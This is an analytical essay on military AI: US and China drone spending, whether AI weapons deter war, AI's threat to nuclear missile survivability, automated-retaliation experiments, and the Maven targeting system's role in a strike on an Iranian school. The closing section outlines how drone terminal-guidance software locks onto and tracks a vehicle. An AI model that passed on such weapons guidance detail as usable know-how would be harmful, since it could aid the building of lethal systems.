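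The midterm elections in November made that unlikely. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said later that month that Congress was out of time for one. The Senate's defence bill offers $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. This includes an additional $3 billion for the drone office, for which the Pentagon had requested up to $54.6 billion.

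Congress had not settled the final figure by late November. Even $3 billion would be about 13 times what the office received the year before, and the senators described the drone work as necessary. Still, Congress acted differently during the bomber gap, when it gave the military more than the president wanted. Even public information could mislead a rival. A Chinese planner who treated the April request as a measure of American strength would have overestimated that strength by far more than 25 percent.

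Production figures give another reason for caution. In December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, at just under $3,000 each. Ferguson puts Ukraine's output at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, so the American order would equal 17 to 34 days of Ukrainian production. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year, a figure that seems to include civilian drones. These figures measure factory output and are weak evidence about AI, since a person still steers many small drones.

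Anduril began producing the Fury, its self-flying combat drone, three months early, and a defence official quoted in the Times linked the early start to the gap with China. This is the best evidence that one rival's progress speeds up another's. The parade in Beijing may explain the early start, but it can't explain the programme itself, because the US Air Force had picked Anduril to develop the aircraft in April 2024 and Anduril had announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, months before the parade.

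### What is known about China and Russia

No one outside the Chinese government has a good figure for what China spends on military AI. Some researchers told the Times that the amount was comparable to American spending. Budgets are classified, and the total would be hard to calculate even if they weren't, because China uses financial incentives to draw private companies into defence work. It is unclear how much of a subsidy to a firm that sells both farm and army drones should count. There is no overall figure for Russia either, but there is evidence that it has put money into drones and autonomy and tested the results in Ukraine. Ferguson argues that Russia lags badly in every layer of AI, from chips to models, which is compatible with American officials' belief that it was ahead in drone factories.

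Procurement notices are a better guide to what China wants. In the Georgetown CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a large language model to pick these out of a larger set. They had a model translate the requests, then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

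The researchers concentrated on software for command, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots and uncrewed vehicles for later work, so the study contains little about the kind of drone that appeared in the parade. It also leaves out classified purchases. The researchers didn't count requests by type because many were too vague to sort.

Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the military was experimenting. It was looking beyond its traditional suppliers to commercial firms, although many notices excluded new start-ups by requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for software to detect submarines in sonar recordings or to track ships by combining data from several sensors.

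Part of this looks like an arms race. Probasco and colleagues found a persistent Chinese interest in countering American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. Probasco also told the Times about an attempt to replicate the Joint Fires Network, an American system that links sensors and weapons around the world. Other requests had little to do with the United States. The Chinese military wanted better forecasts of fog and tides, and portable equipment for making deepfakes in Tibet. It also values decision-support systems partly because it doubts the judgment of its officers. A general with that worry would want the software even if the Pentagon had none, so in Richardson's model this demand belongs in the grievance term rather than in the reaction to a rival.

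The requests don't show whether any of these products worked. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Desmarais that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military in any way. That seems too strong, given that the military had advertised for thousands of AI products, but buying software doesn't mean using it. Verdi also said that a main argument for building autonomous weapons is the fear that a rival will build them first. A government acting on that fear is reacting to an arsenal that may not exist yet, which makes the arsenal even easier to overestimate.

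The CSET researchers recommend that the United States invest in hiding its forces from Chinese sensors, reform its slow purchasing, and talk to China about the responsible use of decision-support systems. These suggestions are reasonable, and most of them also show how the reaction term works in practice. China looks for software to find American submarines, and an American research centre gives that as a reason to spend more on protecting them.

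### An arms race or a new kind of electricity?

Michael Horowitz told the Times that AI is a general-purpose technology and that, to the extent it is changing the American military, it is doing so the way electricity, computers or the aeroplane did. This comparison challenges the whole idea of an AI arms race.

Rivalry may not fully explain why states build AI weapons. Armies adopted electric light because it was useful, rather than to catch up with an enemy. A general-purpose technology also spreads, so a lead in it may not last. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) made that argument about AI as a whole, calling the American-Chinese contest "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* points out that the two countries differ in goals and strategies, even though American officials speak of a single race that the country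 cannot lose.

But one of Horowitz's own examples weakens his argument. The bomber gap was a scare about aeroplanes, a general-purpose technology that also carried mail and passengers. Rivals can race to build a particular weapon out of a technology that everyone uses. The argument about spreading is also weaker for weapons than for AI models, which can be copied in an afternoon, because a drone factory takes years to build and Ukraine collected its combat data by fighting a war.

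Some parts of the buildup depend heavily on what a rival does, and these best fit an arms race. If China stopped building AI weapons, the United States might still want some combat drones like the Fury, but it would have much less reason to hurry. Likewise, China would have little use for its software that hunts for American submarines if the United States withdrew them.

Rivalry with China only partly explains the Pentagon's spending on cheap attack drones. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget request, justified the spending by pointing to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with large numbers of cheap drones, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon was copying what had worked in Ukraine. It would probably want such drones even if China had none, though fear of a war over Taiwan affects how many it requests.

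Ordinary office software is at the other end. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, in its first five months, according to Fudan University. Hegseth's strategy lists the platform alongside Swarm Forge and describes everything on the list as part of a race. But Horowitz is right about the platform. Chinese restraint would hardly affect its use, since a supply clerk who uses a chatbot to draft a report isn't responding to Beijing.

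Rivalry with China has become a stronger reason for the United States to keep developing Project Maven. Shanahan helped create it in 2017 because the military was collecting more drone footage than its analysts could watch, a problem it would have had without any rival. By 2026 China was trying to build similar systems, and Probasco told the Times she suspected that it already had something like Maven. American officers now have to plan for an opponent that can find targets as quickly as they can.

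## Whether AI weapons can deter war as nuclear weapons have

In his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Palmer Luckey (2025) argued that this buildup could prevent a war. In his view, countries fight only when they disagree about who would win, and Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because he believed he could win. If both sides knew beforehand what their AI weapons could do, he reasoned, the side that was going to lose would not start the fight.

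Luckey sells the machines, but the argument is much older than his company. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made it in 1973, and the political scientist James Fearon analyzed it as a bargaining problem in 1995. Suppose two states claim a territory worth 100 to each, and war would cost each 20. If both think the attacker has a 60 percent chance of winning, the attacker expects 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting and the defender expects 40 − 20 = 20. Any deal that gives the attacker between 40 and 80 leaves both better off than war. But if the attacker puts its chances at 80 percent and the defender puts the attacker's chances at 30 percent, the attacker expects 80 − 20 = 60 and the defender expects 70 − 20 = 50. No deal can satisfy both, because they would need at least 110 between them and the territory is worth only 100.

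When both sides put the attacker's chance of winning at 60 percent, there is no war, but the defender has to give up at least 40 percent of the territory. To keep all of it, the defender must be strong and the attacker must know it. If both sides put the attacker's chance at 10 percent, the attacker expects 10 − 20 = −10 from war and does better by not attacking.

Luckey wants China to make that calculation about Taiwan. He described an invasion in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days and Taiwan falls within weeks. In his second version, drones that allies have already stationed nearby take off within seconds, and unmanned submarines and robotic sentries stop the landing. A Chinese leader who expected that defense would not order the invasion.

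This is a good argument for being visibly strong, but two rivals can't both succeed by following it. Luckey wants adversaries to know "they can't compete", and China could reasonably want the same of the United States. Leaders also sometimes attack when they expect to lose a long war. In 1941 Japan's leaders knew that American industry far outproduced theirs, and they attacked Pearl Harbor partly because an oil embargo was weakening Japan every month.

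Luckey's drones would also differ from nuclear weapons by deterring through denial, which means convincing an attacker that its attack would fail. Nuclear weapons deter mostly through punishment, the threat that an attacker would lose its cities even if its attack succeeded. Leaders have often gambled on beating an army, but they would find it much harder to accept losing Shanghai or Chicago.

### Testing AI weapons against the nuclear conditions

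Nuclear deterrence has five requirements. Mutual destruction must be certain, and both sides must understand that it is. Enough weapons must survive a first strike. The attacker must have no adequate defence against them. The victim must know who attacked. Leaders must weigh the consequences before they act.

AI weapons do worst on certainty. A nuclear warhead that worked in tests will destroy a city whatever the people there do. A thousand drones might wreck an airbase, or they might all miss because the defenders found the right frequency to jam. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), Peter Robinson read Luckey a warning by Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. Luckey replied that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots, and that engineers can build and verify flight software that responds in exactly the same way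 every time.

He may be right about a single aircraft. But two chess programs that always choose the same move in the same position can still play a game that neither programmer foresaw, because each programmer has seen only one of the programs. Deterrence also depends on what the enemy knows, so a proof that Anduril keeps in its files won't deter China.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, worked through this problem with an imaginary naval blockade. The defender's unmanned vessels will attack any ship that comes within a set distance, and the defender has tried to tell the enemy so. What happens next depends on whether the weapons are predictable and whether the enemy got the message:

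| | The enemy understands the threat | The enemy doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons behave predictably | Both sides know where the line is and what crossing it would do | The enemy has to guess, and may sail into a fight it would have avoided |
| The weapons don't behave predictably | The defender is bluffing, perhaps without knowing it | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the first case the most stable, but secrecy makes it hard to reach. The United States could tell the Soviet Union how powerful its warheads were without weakening them, but explaining how a drone recognises a warship would help China disguise its warships. Sacks suggests demonstrating a new weapon in a large exercise, partly because China would then suspect that the Americans were hiding even better ones. That might deter an attack, but it would also encourage China to overestimate American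 weapons and build more of its own.

AI weapons could be good at surviving a first strike, since thousands of small drones in ordinary shipping containers would be hard to target. But storing weapons cheaply can make them easier to destroy. Luckey told Robinson that the navy could keep autonomous ships in dry dock, in giant wrappers full of argon gas, until a war came. This would save a lot on maintenance, but a fleet kept in a few known docks would be as vulnerable as bombers on an open airfield.

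Nuclear weapons are unusual because there is no defence against them. If a defence stops 90 of 100 warheads, the other ten can still destroy ten cities, but if it stops 900 of 1,000 small drones, an airbase can probably survive the rest. The Pentagon is seeking billions for defences against drones, and Anduril also sells such defences. Luckey boasted at TED that his engineers took one interceptor from a napkin sketch to combat in less than 24 months. A drone fleet that deters an enemy now may therefore not deter it in two years.

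It can also be hard to tell who carried out an attack with AI weapons. Satellites can detect a ballistic missile launch, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but many more groups can assemble drones from commercial parts. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Uncertainty about the attacker is a serious problem for deterring sabotage and small raids, but it hardly matters for an invasion of Taiwan, which nobody could disguise.

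Leaders would still weigh the likely losses before a war between AI arsenals, but those losses would be different. Sacks points out that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the risk of casualties, which may remove a political barrier to escalation. Nuclear weapons made leaders more afraid to start a war, but drones may make them less afraid, at least if they expect to lose only drones.

An AI arsenal would therefore deter war much as a strong conventional army does. Strong armies prevent some wars, but they did not prevent the First World War, even though all the great powers had them in 1914.

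### How many warheads would get through

AI may matter more for its effect on existing nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country has N warheads, each with a chance s of surviving a first strike and then a chance p of getting past the enemy's defences. On average, about N × s × p will arrive. Deterrence holds if the attacker expects the damage from those warheads to outweigh what it would gain by attacking.

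Better detection lowers s. Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers, each carrying one warhead, and p is 0.8. Suppose also that an attacker that finds a launcher in time destroys it nine times out of ten. If the attacker finds a share q of the launchers in time, then s = 1 − 0.9q.

| Launchers found in time (q) | Chance of survival (s) | Warheads that survive | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
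| 50% | 0.55 | 110 | 88 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 56 | 45 |
| 95% | 0.145 | 29 | 23 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 22 | 17 |

Seventeen warheads could kill millions of people, and it is hard to think of a gain that would be worth that. In peacetime, then, deterrence should hold even in the last row. But a leader who is convinced that war is coming anyway has a reason to strike first. If the other country fires first, 160 warheads arrive, but if the leader strikes first and finds 99 percent of its launchers, only 17 do. The other country can work this out too, which gives it a reason to fire before it loses its launchers.

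Missile defence adds to the danger. The example treats p as fixed, but a country with a limited number of interceptors can stop a larger share of a small attack. If it can shoot down 20 warheads, 90 of 110 surviving warheads still get through, but only 2 of 22 do.

These averages don't show how widely the number of surviving launchers could vary, which should make an attacker hesitate. Launchers don't survive independently of each other. If the defender blinds the satellites that track them, nearly all of them survive, and an attacker expecting 17 warheads could face 160.

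### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers warn AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI is making it much harder for the missiles to survive.

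Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The figure refers to how long the United States would take to decide, not how long China's leaders would have.

A faster American decision would give a mobile Chinese launcher less time to move before a missile arrived. At 60 kilometres an hour, the launcher would travel 15 to 30 kilometres during the traditional decision time of 15 to 30 minutes, but only 1.5 kilometres in 90 seconds. The area in which it could be hiding grows with the square of that distance, so on decision time alone, the area would be 100 to 400 times smaller. But a missile from the American mainland also needs about half an hour to reach China. The launcher would therefore have 31.5 minutes to move instead of 45 to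 60, and the area would shrink by only about half to 70 percent. A quick decision would help much more if the weapon came from a nearby submarine or aircraft.

The two researchers were also describing what the United States might do. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, adds that the investigation doesn't show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. Military academics have their own reasons to stress a threat, such as winning research funding. Still, more than 100 studies are good evidence that the worry is common among advisers to China's armed forces.

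China is already acting in ways consistent with this worry, and each of its measures raises one of the terms in N × s × p. It has about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have roughly 1,800 deployed. China has also spread its forces out, testing a long-range missile from a submarine in July and building about 320 silos in its northern deserts. An attacker that aimed two warheads at every silo would use 640, more than a third of the American deployed force, even if many of the silos were empty. Chinese researchers are also studying how AI could help missiles get past defences, which would raise p.

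Although all of this may be purely defensive, American planners will see a growing arsenal. Noude reports that the same fear could make China less willing to accept limits on that arsenal.

### Why retaliation may stay secure

Experts have disagreed for years about whether AI could expose a nuclear force. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in 2017 to look ahead to 2040. At one of them, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group disagreed. It included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes and another learns to spot them. The group argued that nearly all learning software can be fooled by such fakes, so a state could use them to hide its launchers.

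The workshops are old, and image recognition has improved enormously since, but so has the software for making fakes. Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a program is right 99 percent of the time about both missile launchers and ordinary lorries. If it scans 200 launchers and 100,000 lorries, it will find 198 of the launchers and report 1,000 lorries as launchers. An attacker could check the reports more closely, but the launchers would be moving in the meantime. Decoys make the problem worse because the defender can design them to fool the program.

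Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who compared AI to electricity, is also doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he accepts that drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods and that software could combine information from many sensors almost in real time. But an attacker would have to track all the launchers across a large country at once, send their positions to its weapons, and hit them even if they had moved, all while the enemy tried to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

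Submarines are even harder to track. A navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to pick out the sound of a passing submarine. But underwater drones are small and carry little power, and communicating through seawater is difficult, so a sensor might detect a submarine and be unable to report it in time. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz argues that monitoring these would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. A Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles, so a single submarine that escaped could destroy several cities.

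AI could even make a crisis calmer in one respect, by detecting a missile launch sooner and giving a leader more time to think before responding.

The technical case that a country could still retaliate after a first strike is strong, at least for submarines. But Geist and Lohn point out that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it only seems capable, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that already does. This is likely because a country facing an almost finished system may want to act before it is complete.

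In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that conventional attacks by autonomous weapons might also provoke nuclear retaliation if they hit sites connected with nuclear weapons. He says that India attacked such sites in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons, which is reassuring, but this is only one case.

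Horowitz concludes that the more confident a country is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A country that doubts its forces would survive an attack might fire as soon as its sensors indicated one, authorise officers in advance to fire without orders, or hand part of the decision to a machine.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

The Soviet Union developed a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter and also known as Dead Hand. It used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Accounts differ on whether it ever entered full service.

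Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation, but Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz wondered whether a government could instead use automation to win a confrontation. Under mutually assured destruction, a nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. The confrontation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, because the computer would fire even when no sane leader would.

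Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin has threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his troops, and whether Britain should join the attack.

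The researchers ran the experiment three times and released a first draft in May 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, while the members of Parliament, who were far fewer, read both in random order. The second and third runs dropped a sentence saying outright that a computer would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect.

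| People surveyed | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for crossing Putin's line | Expected chance of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower | No significant change |

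Automating the threat affected the public and the politicians differently. The public found the automated threat more believable, and in the first experiment 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. The politicians didn't find it more believable, but they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters. Either is possible, but the researchers proposed both explanations after seeing the results.

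The effects were also modest. Nine points among 117 politicians is a net shift of about ten people. And the scenario said that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Proving this would be the hardest part for a real government. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state would be unlikely to share the source code, and that any state that could gain from such a system could also gain by pretending to have one. They think that even a reasonable suspicion might make an opponent consider backing down, but they didn't test that.

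The experiment is worrying for Luckey's argument because the more convincing threat protected an invasion. A machine that is certain to fire can help an aggressor keep what it has taken as easily as it can help a defender. The experiment also had only one automated side. If NATO had automated its response too, neither side could have backed down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction, the doctrine that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, applies deterrence to the race for superintelligence rather than to weapons. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate the others.

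The main criticism is that nobody could be sure when to carry out a threat of sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI exists, when a rival's project may look much like an ordinary commercial one. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but if it acted on a guess, it might bomb a harmless data centre and start a war. Sabotage might also only delay the project, especially if its developers kept copies of the software elsewhere.

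Nuclear deterrence is safest when neither side can destroy the other's missiles, but mutual assured AI malfunction works only while each side's AI projects remain easy to destroy. A state that moved its data centres underground for protection would therefore weaken the deterrent.

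## How AI selects targets and what human approval adds

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of the project Jack Shanahan helped create in 2017. In an explainer by Al-Monitor (2026), Aalok Mehta of CSIS calls it "essentially an overlay", which combines satellite images, sensor readings and reports on troops in one picture.

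Maven is a decision-support system, and officials point to the human in the loop when asked about mistakes. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in The Washington Post, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). How well this protects civilians depends on what the human can check and how much time they have to check it.

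### From a satellite image to an air strike

Maven starts by collecting data. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

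Next, image-recognition programs search the drone and satellite pictures. When a program finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. Planners can also have Maven list and rank targets. They can change the ranking to favour, for example, targets that are close or that a strike would probably destroy, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

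A Pentagon official demonstrated the later steps at a Palantir conference a week after the war began. The New York Times describes an officer using a mouse to select a row of white trucks outside a warehouse on a satellite feed. Within seconds the software suggested a weapon, calculated the fuel and ammunition, weighed the cost and produced a strike plan. The user can then order the strike and watch the damage through the same drones and satellites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that the human part amounted to "left click, right click, left click".

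The official procedure is much longer. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets it out in six steps:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches targets with available weapons.
4. A lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
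6. Operations staff send orders to the units.

A three-star commander usually gives the approval. The demonstration doesn't show whether Stanley's three clicks come at the end of weeks of this work or replace much of it.

It also showed only one way a target can get onto the list. The trucks were in view, so an officer could look at them. A building usually comes from a database maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency, where each entry has its own number and an agency responsible for updating it. Specialists may add a building years before a commander considers striking it, and the entry may go unreviewed until then. Maven can rank the entry in seconds, but errors in the entry can make the ranking wrong.

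Anthropic's language model, Claude, was part of Maven when the war began. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps the other programs work together and simplifies the operator's job. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Planners could also use it to generate lists from the database. These accounts are consistent if Claude was selecting from entries that people had made earlier.

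How much faster this makes an army is harder to establish. The best-known figure comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Emelia Probasco documented that result in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), but she told the Times that the claims about Maven might be overstated, and that much of the American advantage came from the amount of data and the skill of the users. Her doubt deserves weight because she knows the favourable evidence well. An exercise is also easier than a war, because no enemy is attacking the targeting cell or trying as hard to hide from it.

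Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, and CSIS says Maven has too, so its current accuracy is probably higher. Accuracy still matters when judging the claim that Maven does the work of 2,000 people.

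### The strikes on Iran

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. By 11 March Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, about 460 a day. Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five people told The Washington Post that both militaries were using Maven.

The thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, came from lists prepared in advance. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent thousands of hours preparing their lists, and the United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades. Planners added hundreds more locations in the last few weeks. Three people familiar with the vetting told the Post that some of the older targets may not have been rechecked.

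On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The mistake seems to have begun long before anyone used Maven. Satellite images show the school in the same compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Ten years later, the target database still listed the site as military. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had displayed warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and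 that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Another surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the school, but the information never reached the database.

Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, as the policy requires, but the school was still hit.

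Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon hadn't published them by 23 October.

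The school may well have been hit even without AI. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list, and analysts can overlook a fence whether or not they use software. But a slower campaign would have left more time for someone to respond to the warnings. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could verify it. I think that is the most plausible account of AI's part in the strike, though the unpublished report could change it.

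### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose Maven proposes 1,000 targets and one officer reviews them all. The review takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds per target, or 83 hours at five minutes per target. If 90 percent of the proposals are correct, 100 are wrong, and an officer who catches half of those leaves 50 wrong targets on the list.

| Share of proposals that are correct | Wrong targets proposed | Left if reviewers catch half | Left if reviewers catch 90% |
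|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a suspected militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers it interviewed said they knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently.

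Checking 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes about 83 hours of work, which 20 officers could finish in a little over four hours. A serious check, with new satellite images and a lawyer's opinion, might take two hours per target, or 2,000 hours in total. That is 250 eight-hour shifts, but if Maven really lets 20 people do what 2,000 did, a commander could assign some of the other 1,980 to checking. An army that reviews its targets in seconds has usually chosen to use the labor it saved to move faster instead of checking more carefully.

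Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a goal of examining 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split the work, each would have 72 seconds per target.

A reviewer's independence can matter more than the time they spend. More time doesn't help much if they look at the same faulty evidence as the software. An officer who spent an hour rereading the database entry for Minab would have ended up more confident but still wrong. A glance at a recent satellite picture would have been more useful, because a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017.

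### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Reviewers can also ignore good evidence in front of them. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to steer while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. They knew the gauges were always right and the computer sometimes wasn't. When the computer missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer's instructions contradicted the gauges, students followed them about 65 percent of the time.

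Those students were steering as well as checking, so some may have been too busy to look. A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and three colleagues was closer to targeting. More than 500 people watched a quick series of aerial images, some labelled as enemies and others as civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its label and decided whether it was an enemy and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them advice, which was in fact random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

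This result is striking, but the images were meant to be hard to remember, and people who are guessing have little reason to trust their own judgment. The participants also weren't trained analysts, and no one would have died if they got it wrong. A targeting officer at Central Command might do better, but would also have more reason to trust the system than the participants did, because it had been right many times before.

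Training might help, but a small amount may not. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly suspicious of it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew the most were better balanced. The U.S. Army planned an eight-hour course for soldiers who operate Maven, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. If soldiers resemble the people in the survey, a course that short could leave some of them relying on AI too much.

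Accountability seems to work too. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told some students that they would later have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. These students checked the computer more carefully and made fewer errors. An officer whose superiors ask only how many targets the team approved has an incentive to check less carefully.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

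Maven's proposals at least go to a person before anyone fires, but a small attack drone can take over from its pilot at the very end of its flight, when the pilot can no longer see or steer it.

The pilots of many attack drones in Ukraine watch live video from the drone and control it by radio. This link weakens as the drone descends towards its target, because hills and trees block the signal and interference from any jammer near the target gets stronger. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software, usually called terminal guidance, that can fly the drone the last few hundred metres.

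In outline, the pilot puts a box around a vehicle on the screen while the link is still good. The drone's computer stores the pattern of light and dark inside the box, looks for the closest match in the next video frame, and repeats this many times a second. If the vehicle moves to the right in the picture, the drone turns right. Better programs measure how fast the direction to the vehicle is changing and turn the drone several times as fast, perhaps 6 to 10 degrees a second if the direction changes by 2 degrees a second. When the direction stops changing and the vehicle keeps getting bigger in the picture, the two are on course to collide.

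A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to reach its target. If it loses its radio link at the start, it can continue without the pilot, but the pilot can't call it off. If an ambulance pulls up beside the target after ten seconds, the pilot probably won't know and couldn't stop the drone anyway. The software can also fail, for example by matching the target to a different vehicle when smoke hides the original.

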